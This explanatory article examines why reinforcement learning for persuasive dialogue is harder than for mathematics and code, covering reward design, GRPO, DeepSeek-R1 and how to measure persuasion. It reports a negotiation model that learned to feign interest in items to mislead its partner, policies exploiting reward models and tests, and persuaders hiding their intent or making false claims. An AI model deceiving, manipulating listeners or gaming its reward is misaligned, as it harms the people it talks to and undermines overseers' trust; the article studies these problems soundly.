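# Reinforcement learning for persuasive dialogue: why it is harder than for mathematics and code

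## Background on reinforcement learning, dialogue and persuasion

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. The program makes an attempt, the attempt receives a score, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In persuasive dialogue, researchers use it to train a language model to change what a person believes or decides over several turns of conversation. The same method has made language models strong at mathematics and programming, where another program can check the answer and so provide a *verifiable reward*. A conversation has no such check because nobody can inspect the listener's mind. A remark in the second turn may also determine what happens in the sixth.

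In a simple example, a study participant has earned a small bonus and has agreed to talk with a language model. The model has six turns to ask the participant to give part of the bonus to a charity. The participant, who knows the other party is a program, may keep the whole bonus. The model is the *persuader* and the participant is the *listener*. The example is based on an experiment in which both parties were people. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) paired crowd workers online and asked one in each pair to persuade the other to give part of the task payment to Save the Children. Both then entered their donations privately.

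### Policy, rollout, reward and return

A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next message given the conversation so far. A language model's policy assigns probabilities to the possible next messages, and training changes these probabilities. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy, such as a written solution in mathematics or, in the charity example, a whole conversation including the participant's replies.

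The *reward* is the number that training tries to make larger. A simple choice for the charity example is the share of the bonus that the participant gives: 0 for nothing, 0.5 for half, 1 for all of it. Designers can give a reward once, for how the conversation ended (an *outcome reward*), or at each turn, for progress made in that turn (a *process reward*). The *return* is the total over the rollout:

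$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With only six turns there is little reason to discount, so $\gamma$ can be 1. If only the last turn has a nonzero reward, the return is then the donation. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest *expected* return, the average over many participants.

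A common way to get there is to collect a batch of rollouts and compare each return with the batch average. Suppose four conversations end in donations of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6 of the bonus. The average is 0.2, so the last conversation did 0.4 better than average. That difference is its *advantage*, and the update makes all six of the model's messages in that conversation more likely, including any clumsy one that the participant happened to overlook. (GRPO, a method common in recent work on mathematics, makes this comparison among several attempts at the same problem.)

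### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

To apply the theory, researchers write the conversation as a series of states and actions. The state $s_t$ is the dialogue so far, and the action $a_t$ is the model's next message. The listener then replies with a message $u_t$, and the new state is the old transcript with both messages added: $s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, u_t)$. The policy controls only $a_t$, so the transition probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that a person who has had this conversation and just read this message replies with $u_t$. A model solving an equation also moves from state to state as it writes, but its next state usually doesn't depend on someone else's reply.

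When the next state depends only on the present state and action, the problem is a *Markov decision process*. If the designers knew the transition probabilities, they could work out the value of every message from a recursive equation:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The value of sending message $a$ is its expected immediate reward $R(s,a)$ plus the value of the best continuation, averaged over the possible replies. An opening question can bring no immediate reward and still have a high value, because it leads to states in which a donation is more likely.

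Much of what determines the participant's reply is missing from the transcript. The participant may distrust charities, need the money this week, or have decided to give before the first message arrived. The problem is *partially observed* because the true state includes these beliefs and intentions, but the policy has access only to the transcript and has to estimate them. Suppose that half of all participants are inclined to give, and that 80% of those answer an opening question with interest, as do 40% of the others. An interested reply then raises the probability that the participant is inclined to give from one half to two thirds. One in three participants who reply with interest is not inclined to give.

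So a message can be worth sending just for what the reply reveals, and a donation may have little to do with the persuader. In the batch of four conversations above, the participant who gave 0.6 may simply have been the most generous. Wang and colleagues found that participants who scored higher on agreeableness or concern for others were more likely to donate. They also found that messages explaining how to donate were associated with more donations, but warned that the people who asked how may have already meant to give.

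Even a plain "yes" in the transcript is weak evidence that the listener will donate. In the 300 conversations that Wang and colleagues annotated, 236 listeners agreed to donate. Of these, 88 (37%, though the paper reports 43%) then gave nothing, and 22 gave less than they had promised. A reward based on agreement in the text would have counted all 236 as successes.

### Persuasion and manipulation

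*Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational persuasion, starts from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, while that person keeps freedom of choice. This definition excludes force but leaves much open about the persuader's methods.

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) further distinguish *rational persuasion*, which openly uses reasons and evidence that the listener can examine, from *manipulation*, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how the listener makes decisions. They treat deception as a kind of manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. They also adopt a test from the philosopher Daniel Susser and co-authors for telling persuasion from manipulation. Someone persuaded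 by reasons understands why their belief changed and stands by it, whereas someone who was manipulated cannot explain the change when looking back and feels "played".

Some authors use "persuasion" for both kinds, and others only for persuasion by reasons. Jones and Bergen use the broader sense, partly because people or systems instructed to change someone's opinion tend to mix the two, and partly because there may be no sharp line between them. For example, a message can contain only true facts and still mislead through its choice of facts.

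The wide sense of persuasion also matches what a simple reward measures. In the charity example, a donation earns the same reward whether the participant weighed the charity's record or gave in to guilt. Designers who want only the first kind of persuasion have to build that preference into the reward or restrict the model in some other way.

Training a model to imitate human persuaders can also teach it to make false statements. Some persuaders in the donation experiment told their partners that they would donate too, a strategy that Wang and colleagues call self-modelling, and 42% of all persuaders did donate. The statement can be true when a person makes it, but a model has no bonus to donate, so it would give the listener a false belief by saying the same thing.

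O'Keefe's definition of persuasion requires intention, and whether a language model can intend to persuade is disputed. Jones and Bergen suggest asking whether the behaviour came from examples in the training text, a reward that favoured persuasion, or an instruction in the prompt. When a model is trained with donations as the reward, that reward explains at least part of its persuasive behaviour, whether or not the model can have intentions.

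### Dialogue systems trained by reward, 1997 to 2020

Researchers met most of these difficulties well before large language models. In 1997, Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert began to treat dialogue design as an optimisation problem. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), they argued that any dialogue system amounts to a set of states, a set of actions and a strategy for choosing among those actions. With some assumptions about transitions and costs, such a system becomes a Markov decision process, for which algorithms already existed. Their experiments used a simulated user.

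From the start, it was unclear what reward a dialogue system should optimise. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) considered three obvious rewards for ELVIS, a system that read e-mail to callers over the telephone: user satisfaction, task completion and the caller's effort. None was adequate alone. For instance, making callers confirm every utterance takes effort and lowers their satisfaction without necessarily completing more tasks, while satisfaction by itself ignores whether the caller got the message. Walker therefore fitted a function to data from human callers and used its output as the reward. This early approach resembles today's use of a *reward model* (a model trained on human data to predict the reward that a message or conversation would earn). Training used 219 dialogues from 73 people.

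Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward that was easier to compute. Their telephone system, NJFun, helped callers find things to do in New Jersey. Because the experimenters assigned the tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning, the reward was very close to a verifiable one. A program could compare the system's database query with the assigned task and give +1 for an exact match and −1 otherwise.

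NJFun also compressed each dialogue into one of 62 states. In 42 of them it chose between two actions, mainly whether to ask an open or a restrictive question and whether to confirm what the caller had said. That still allowed $2^{42}$ policies, but 311 training calls with random choices were enough to estimate the transition probabilities by counting. The learned policy raised task completion from 52% to 64% with new callers, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.059). Callers' average rating, on a scale from −1 to 1, went from 0.18 to 0.11, which was not a significant change.

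The charity example has neither advantage. Conversations in free text soon become unique, so nobody can count how often a given transcript leads to a given reply. A program can log the donation, but only after a real person has talked for six turns and made a decision. When a conversation has no task, even the form of the reward is uncertain. Designers of task systems could use a formula such as 20 points for success minus the number of turns. In *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents*, Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018) considered it unclear which reward was best for open-ended chat. They tried +1 for each genuine human reply and −1 for each reply swapped in at random from another dialogue. This rewards coherence but does little to measure whether anyone changed their mind.

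Real users are slow and expensive, so most researchers trained dialogue systems on simulated ones. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) calls the gap between simulated users and humans the major limitation of this approach. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) describes a "chicken and egg" problem, because the quality of the simulator shapes the trained policy. It warns that a system trained on an easy simulator can score well and then do worse with real users than a lower-scoring system trained on a harder one. The simulated users in that paper were diners with a written goal (a cuisine, a price range, a part of town), whereas a simulated donor would also need believable reasons to refuse.

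An experiment in negotiation gives some idea of how large the gap can be. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, had two parties divide a few books, hats and balls, with private values that added up to 10 points for each side, so the reward was easy to count. They first trained a model to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then improved it by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of the imitator. (When they let both sides learn, the language drifted away from human usage.) These are the average scores, counting a failed negotiation as zero:

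| Model | Against the imitator | Against people |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 |

The trained model beat its practice partner by a wide margin but lost narrowly to people. It also reached agreement with people less often than the imitator had, in 67% of negotiations compared with 77%. When Lewis and colleagues added planning, with the model simulating possible continuations before each message, it outscored people by 4.6 to 4.2, but only 57% of those negotiations ended in a deal.

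They also found that the model feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to it so that it could concede them later. Nobody had designed this behavior, and the people in the training data were generally honest. The model earned points for a good division of the items and lost none for misleading the other side.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, then applied reinforcement learning to the donation task. They used recorded human conversations rather than a simulated listener, arguing that a listener with realistically varied reactions would be as hard to build as the persuader. At each turn, the model wrote several candidate messages. The human persuader's message received the highest reward, a candidate containing a recognised persuasion strategy received a middling one, and a repetitive or inconsistent candidate received the lowest. The conversation then continued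 with the human's message, so no listener replied to the model's own messages during training. The reward also did not take donations into account.

Each version of the system then talked to 50 real users. The full version collected $0.53 on average, against $0.33 for the model it started from. A version without the reinforcement learning step collected more, at $0.62, using only a filter for bad messages and a selector trained on one expert's choices. In that version 72% of users donated, compared with 61% for the full version, although users rated the full version as more persuasive (2.98 against 2.72 out of 5). With 50 people per version, the differences between the full version and the one without reinforcement learning could easily be chance, and Shi and colleagues tested significance only against the starting model. There is no sign in the results that reinforcement learning raised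 donations, which is unsurprising because the reward never measured them.

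## How checkable answers made mathematics and code trainable

In mathematics, the reward can usually measure the result itself. Many problems have a single correct answer, and a short program can compare it with the model's.

### One training step

For example, a model might be trained on a competition problem whose answer is 204. The training software gives the model the problem eight times. The model picks each *token* (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the eight solutions differ. A checking program reads the final answer in each solution and returns a reward of 1 if it is 204 and 0 if it isn't. If two of the eight are right, those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.

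GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, turns these rewards into advantages by comparing each attempt with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

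The update makes the two correct solutions more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. For one problem, it tries to increase

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of solution $i$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a correct solution stops adding to $J$ once it has become 1.2 times as likely, so a single lucky batch cannot change the policy too much. The last term is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model.

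Every token in a correct solution gets the same advantage, including any false start that the model later corrected. This matters less over many problems, because false starts should be at least as common in wrong solutions.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage of a correct attempt depends only on how many others in the group succeeded. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives it as the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct attempts, which is $\sqrt{6/2} = 1.73$ in the example. A single success among eight would get 2.65, and seven successes would get 0.38 each. A rare success thus has a large influence on the model, which helps if the solution is sound and hurts if it was a lucky guess. Some researchers leave out the division by the standard deviation for this reason, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that hard problems with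 few correct attempts then count for less.

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing from a problem that took as much computing as the others. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems that a model practically never solves. On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that a model's performance during training fell as the share of problems with no correct attempts rose (a correlation of −0.86), though a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

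Designers therefore look for problems that the model solves some of the time. A batch of charity conversations in which nobody donates would be as uninformative as eight wrong answers to the same math problem.

### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model trained largely in this way and described the method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a *base model*, which had only learned to predict text, and applied GRPO without first showing it worked solutions. They named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

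Its reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To check accuracy, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer in mathematics, and ran the model's code on test cases in programming contests. The format reward was mainly for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Neither part depended on how the model reasoned. Guo and colleagues did not use a reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies learn to exploit such models in long training runs. They also left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to determine whether a proof was correct.

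Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts. By comparison, NJFun, the telephone system from 2002, learned from 311 calls. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the run cost $202,000, not counting the base model. Including the updates to the model, that is about 4 cents per attempt, too little to hire a human listener for a six-turn conversation.

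The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The solutions also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as the model began to check and revise its work. No one had written examples of this for the training. However, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may already have been trained on similar reasoning.

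R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added example solutions, more reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and a short period of training with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table compares both with DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model through more conventional training:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
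|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (% correct) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs (% fixed) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, quality of open-ended answers (% preferred) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The gains were largest where checking was easiest. Performance on fixing real bugs barely improved, and Guo and colleagues explain that they had not used reinforcement learning on a large scale for this work because tests of real software took too long to run. R1-Zero did far worse than V3 on open-ended answers, so learning to solve checkable problems had not taught it to write answers that people like.

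R1 did much better on that last test, but DeepSeek could use the reward models for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage. With longer training, the policy began to exploit the helpfulness reward model, and its reward kept rising while its results in programming contests got worse. Guo and colleagues conclude that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open challenge for tasks without a reliable check.

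### Proofs and long software tasks in 2026

Less than two years later, AI systems were writing proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems, each with a Lean proof. The results include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and the first construction of a non-sofic group, which settled a central question in group theory. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens.

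Progress then sped up. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, from September, reports that a newer model had resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. The company had begun training the model on August 28. On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad set of further results, many with Lean proofs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced, among other things, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in the theory of computation, is false.

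These results show how much models have improved in a field with a reliable checker. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the August and October 6 announcements include costs and proofs but do not describe how the models were trained.

For software, the nonprofit METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed this horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. METR then added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but getting harder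 to measure. The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. Errors in the estimates of how long people need for the tasks could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement, and they did worse. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is closer to judging a persuasive conversation than any task in mathematics is.

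### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

The usual test gives each model many attempts and counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

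$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A base model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Training that raises the chance per attempt from 2% to 60% makes the model far more useful, but the base model could already solve the problem given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). Trained models usually outperformed their base models when each had one attempt, but with many attempts they solved no more problems, and sometimes fewer.

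In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from a small number of word choices. They had a small base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but inserted the choice of its GRPO-trained version wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, was alone enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%.

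With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so training had reduced the variety of the model's solutions. But when Zhang and colleagues tried to get the same gain by making the base model favour solutions to which it already gave high probability, its results on AIME did not consistently improve. The trained model had learned to make some decisions that the base model would not usually make.

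*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also finds limited change. Its experiments indicate that training alters the model's output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

The choice of training problems seems to explain part of the disagreement. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained copies of one small model on easy problems, on hard problems and on the full set. They then measured the percentage of test problems that each copy solved in 128 attempts:

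| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems was the only approach that improved on the starting model, and it did so only slightly, on two of the three tests. When Nguyen and colleagues continued this training for four times as long, overall results got worse because the model lost its ability to solve easier problems, but it solved more and more of the problems that the starting model had never solved. A test that mixes easy and hard problems can therefore hide progress on the hard ones.

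"Never solved" is a weak standard for a new ability, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will fail 128 times in a row about half the time. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes a limit in principle, which is that standard training of this kind can only reinforce solutions that the model has some chance of producing.

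One way around the limit is to make hard problems solvable during training. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) did this with guidance from a teacher, and its trained model solved more problems at every number of attempts up to 256. Another way is to build on simpler skills, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is about 6 in a million. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the chance becomes 35%. The model can then solve problems it almost never solved before, just by becoming more reliable at each step.

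The two views are less opposed than they sound. Both imply that training a persuasive model depends on what it already does occasionally. If it never says anything that sways a sceptical listener, rewarding it for doing so gives it nothing to learn from.

### What made the method work

DeepSeek could grade millions of attempts because comparing an answer with the correct one or running a short program takes little computation, and its checkers did not need to load a model onto a GPU. The checks are also fast, so the model can learn from an attempt almost immediately. Slow checks make training harder even when they are accurate, as DeepSeek found with real software. Checking persuasion can be slower still, since it may take weeks to find out whether someone's change of mind has lasted.

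A model can restart a math or coding problem as many times as needed. All 16 attempts at a question began from the same text, so any difference in reward had to come from what the model wrote. In the charity example, a participant would remember the first appeal when hearing the second, so 16 attempts would need 16 people. Some would be more generous than others, so a difference in reward could come partly from the person.

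Finally, the checks are accurate, although making them so takes work. For 7,655 programming problems whose official tests were not public, Guo and colleagues had a model generate test cases, then kept only those that correct programs passed and that exposed faulty programs.

Even a careful check can miss things. A program can pass its tests by storing the expected outputs or handling only the cases tested. DeepSeek's training set included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess earned the full reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) shows that a model rewarded only for its final answer can write reasoning that does not clearly support that answer, or that had little effect on it. Lean is much harder to exploit, but someone still has to check that the formal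 statement means what the mathematicians intended.

Once designers notice a faulty test, they can often fix it by adding cases, hiding the tests from the model and running everything again. Reward hacking in persuasion is harder to correct because there may be no right answer to compare the reward with.

### Coding agents also take many turns

Persuasion takes several turns, but so does much of the software work that models now do well. A coding agent that receives a bug report opens files, runs commands, reads error messages, edits the code and runs the tests again. This work has the same structure as a conversation, with commands as the actions and the computer's output as the replies, and an early mistake can ruin the result many turns later.

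Researchers use GRPO for such agents too. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), the model makes several attempts at the next step from the same point in a task, and a check gives each attempt a reward. *Selective Rollout* (2026) instead uses groups of eight complete attempts at tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. About 40% of the attempts used for training had an advantage of zero because every attempt in their group earned the same reward. Stopping some groups early, when their attempts looked likely to end alike, reduced that share to about 28%.

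Training on long interactions is more expensive and gives a weaker signal, but it is possible. The designers of a coding agent can restore the original files, replay the first ten commands and try a different eleventh, then run the finished program to see whether it works. In a persuasive dialogue, they cannot return the listener to the state they were in after the tenth message, and the transcript does not show for certain what the listener believes at the end.

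## Deciding what counts as successful persuasion

Running a program's tests shows whether the program works. Designers of a persuader first have to decide what "works" means. In the charity example, they could ask participants what they think of the charity, count the money they give, see whether they become regular donors, or ask them again a month later what they think. Training on each of these measures would produce a somewhat different persuader.

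### Four possible goals

Most studies measure persuasion by the change in a person's stated attitude. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked UK adults to rate their agreement with three statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100, before and after talking with a language model for about nine minutes. Such ratings are easy to collect and capture small changes that a yes-or-no question would miss. But a person whose rating rises from 40 to 55 may never act on the change.

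A donation or purchase costs the listener money, and a program can log it, but it doesn't show what the listener thinks. People may give away part of a small windfall without caring much about the cause, return what they bought, or give less to another charity to compensate.

A persuader trained to change attitudes may not be good at changing behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no evidence that success at one predicts success at the other. They had language models ask people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and counted a signature only if the participant entered a name and e-mail address. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in their first experiment, the effect on support for the petition was almost unrelated to the effect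 on signing (a correlation of 0.05). In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

With so few data points, these correlations are imprecise. The first is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, so a moderate link could exist. But the mismatch plausibly arose because attitudes moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A persuader rewarded for signatures can therefore do well by getting sympathisers to act, without changing anyone's mind.

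Campaigns often want something later still, such as a vote in November or a habit of regular exercise. Rewarding these outcomes comes closest to the real purpose, but the reward arrives months after the conversation, when news, friends and other campaigns have also influenced the listener. Designers also need records of what people did, because people misreport it. In a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) used turnout records to identify the 28% of participants who said they had voted but had not. The estimated effects were nearly the same for these people as for accurate reporters, so misreporting distorted the measured level of turnout more than the comparison between groups. Turnout records don't show whom anyone voted for.

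The last candidate is a belief that still holds after a month. This excludes the many changes that vanish overnight. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o moved attitudes by 8.8 points immediately and 3.2 points a month later, while a written message moved them by 6.1 points and then 3.0. The conversation had a clear advantage at first and almost none after a month, although the later comparison is uncertain by about two points either way. A designer could therefore choose a different format depending on when they measured attitudes.

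Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that their models' effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after four and a half months. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found no detectable fading in people's self-reported humility, but after only 14 days.

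Even a lasting belief may be too narrow a goal if the purpose is to help people judge claims for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged claims more accurately while a chatbot helped them, but their accuracy declined when they then judged new items alone.

### What the goal has to rule out

A persuader can raise any of these measures by lying, so the definition of success has to account for false claims. Designers cannot rely on listeners to notice them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues fact-checked the conversations in their study and found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of false claims and how strongly listeners felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Designers should therefore measure accuracy separately, especially because selecting messages for persuasiveness can lower it.

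Pressure is harder to define. In the petition experiments, one strategy led people through increasingly specific promises, and another had them imagine regretting that they had not acted. Both increased signing, but the number of signatures does not show whether people felt free to refuse. The models also had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and participants learned this only afterwards. If success required the persuader to be open about its purpose, none of those conversations would count.

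Designers can write such rules as limits. If $\Delta(\pi)$ is the average effect of policy $\pi$, $F(\pi)$ its rate of false claims and $C(\pi)$ its rate of messages that put improper pressure on the listener, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Delta(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\pi) \le f,\ \ C(\pi) \le c$$

where $f$ and $c$ are the highest rates that the designers accept. Simply deducting points for violations is weaker. If a false claim costs 0.1 of reward and raises the expected donation by 0.2, the policy gains by making it.

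A refusal can also be a good outcome. Suppose a participant asks how much of each donation reaches children, gets an accurate answer, and keeps the bonus because the rent is due. Persuasion in O'Keefe's sense leaves listeners free to say no, and some will. If the reward is the donation, this conversation gets a reward of zero, as does one where the participant left in irritation. Training would then make the model's messages in both conversations less likely.

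To tell the two apart, designers could ask participants what they understood and whether they would decide the same way again. If informed refusals were rewarded, however, a policy could earn the reward by describing the charity and never asking for money. Designers could instead leave these refusals out of the update, so that the policy learns nothing from them. Mathematics does not have this difficulty because a correct answer is correct for everyone, while whether a particular person should donate depends partly on what that person can afford.

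### Why a control group is necessary

If a participant donates 60% of the bonus, the persuader's contribution is the difference between that and what the same person would have given without the conversation:

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

Here $Y_i(1)$ is what participant $i$ gives after talking with the persuader, and $Y_i(0)$ is what they would have given otherwise. Nobody can observe both. Researchers can, however, assign people to the two situations at random and subtract the averages:

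$$\hat{\Delta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{persuaded}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

If the persuaded group gives 50% on average and the control group gives 35%, the persuader raised donations by 15 percentage points. A reward based on the raw donation would credit the persuader with all 50.

The control group should have the same experience as the treatment group, except for the persuasion. In the petition experiments, the control group also chatted with a language model, but about a neutral subject such as recycling or antibiotics, and both groups answered the same questions twice. If the control group had no conversation, the difference between the groups would include any effect of talking to a chatbot. Researchers comparing two policies can use one as the control for the other, but this shows only which is more persuasive, not whether either has any effect.

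Very different individual changes can also produce the same average. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest not at all, or that half moved by 30 and half moved 10 points the other way. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) lists the strengthening of false beliefs among resistant participants as a possible harm to assess. Researchers can look for it by estimating separate averages for groups they can identify in advance, such as people who strongly disagreed at the start, but each group must then be large enough to give a reliable estimate.

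### How many people a comparison takes

People's ratings vary for many reasons unrelated to the persuader, and this noise determines how many people a study needs. To compare two policies, the approximate number per group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\, \sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. The two $z$ values, 1.96 and 0.84, correspond to a test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

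Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured a difference of 2.32 points when a reward model chose the messages. Detecting a difference of that size requires about 1,820 people in each group, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points.

Their results let us replace this assumption with an estimate. The comparison behind the 2.32 points included about 19,300 people and had a standard error of 0.218. For two groups of equal size, the standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, which gives a standard deviation of about 15.2 points. This is the spread after adjusting for each person's rating before the conversation. Without that adjustment, their regression results imply a spread of about 22 points.

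| Outcome | Standard deviation (points) | People per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Final rating, assumed spread | 25 | 1,820 |
| Final rating, measured spread | 22 | 1,410 |
| Final rating, adjusted for the first rating | 15.2 | 670 |
| Yes-or-no decision, at most | 50 | 7,290 |

Asking the question both before and after the conversation therefore cuts the required number of conversations by about half. Even then, if each policy talks to only one person and the adjusted ratings follow a bell curve, the better policy gets the higher rating only about 54% of the time.

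Measuring the outcome a month later requires even more participants. If the difference between the policies shrinks to 40% of its original size, roughly as the overall effect of conversation did, the required number grows by a factor of $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$, to about 4,200 per policy. Some participants will also not return for the follow-up.

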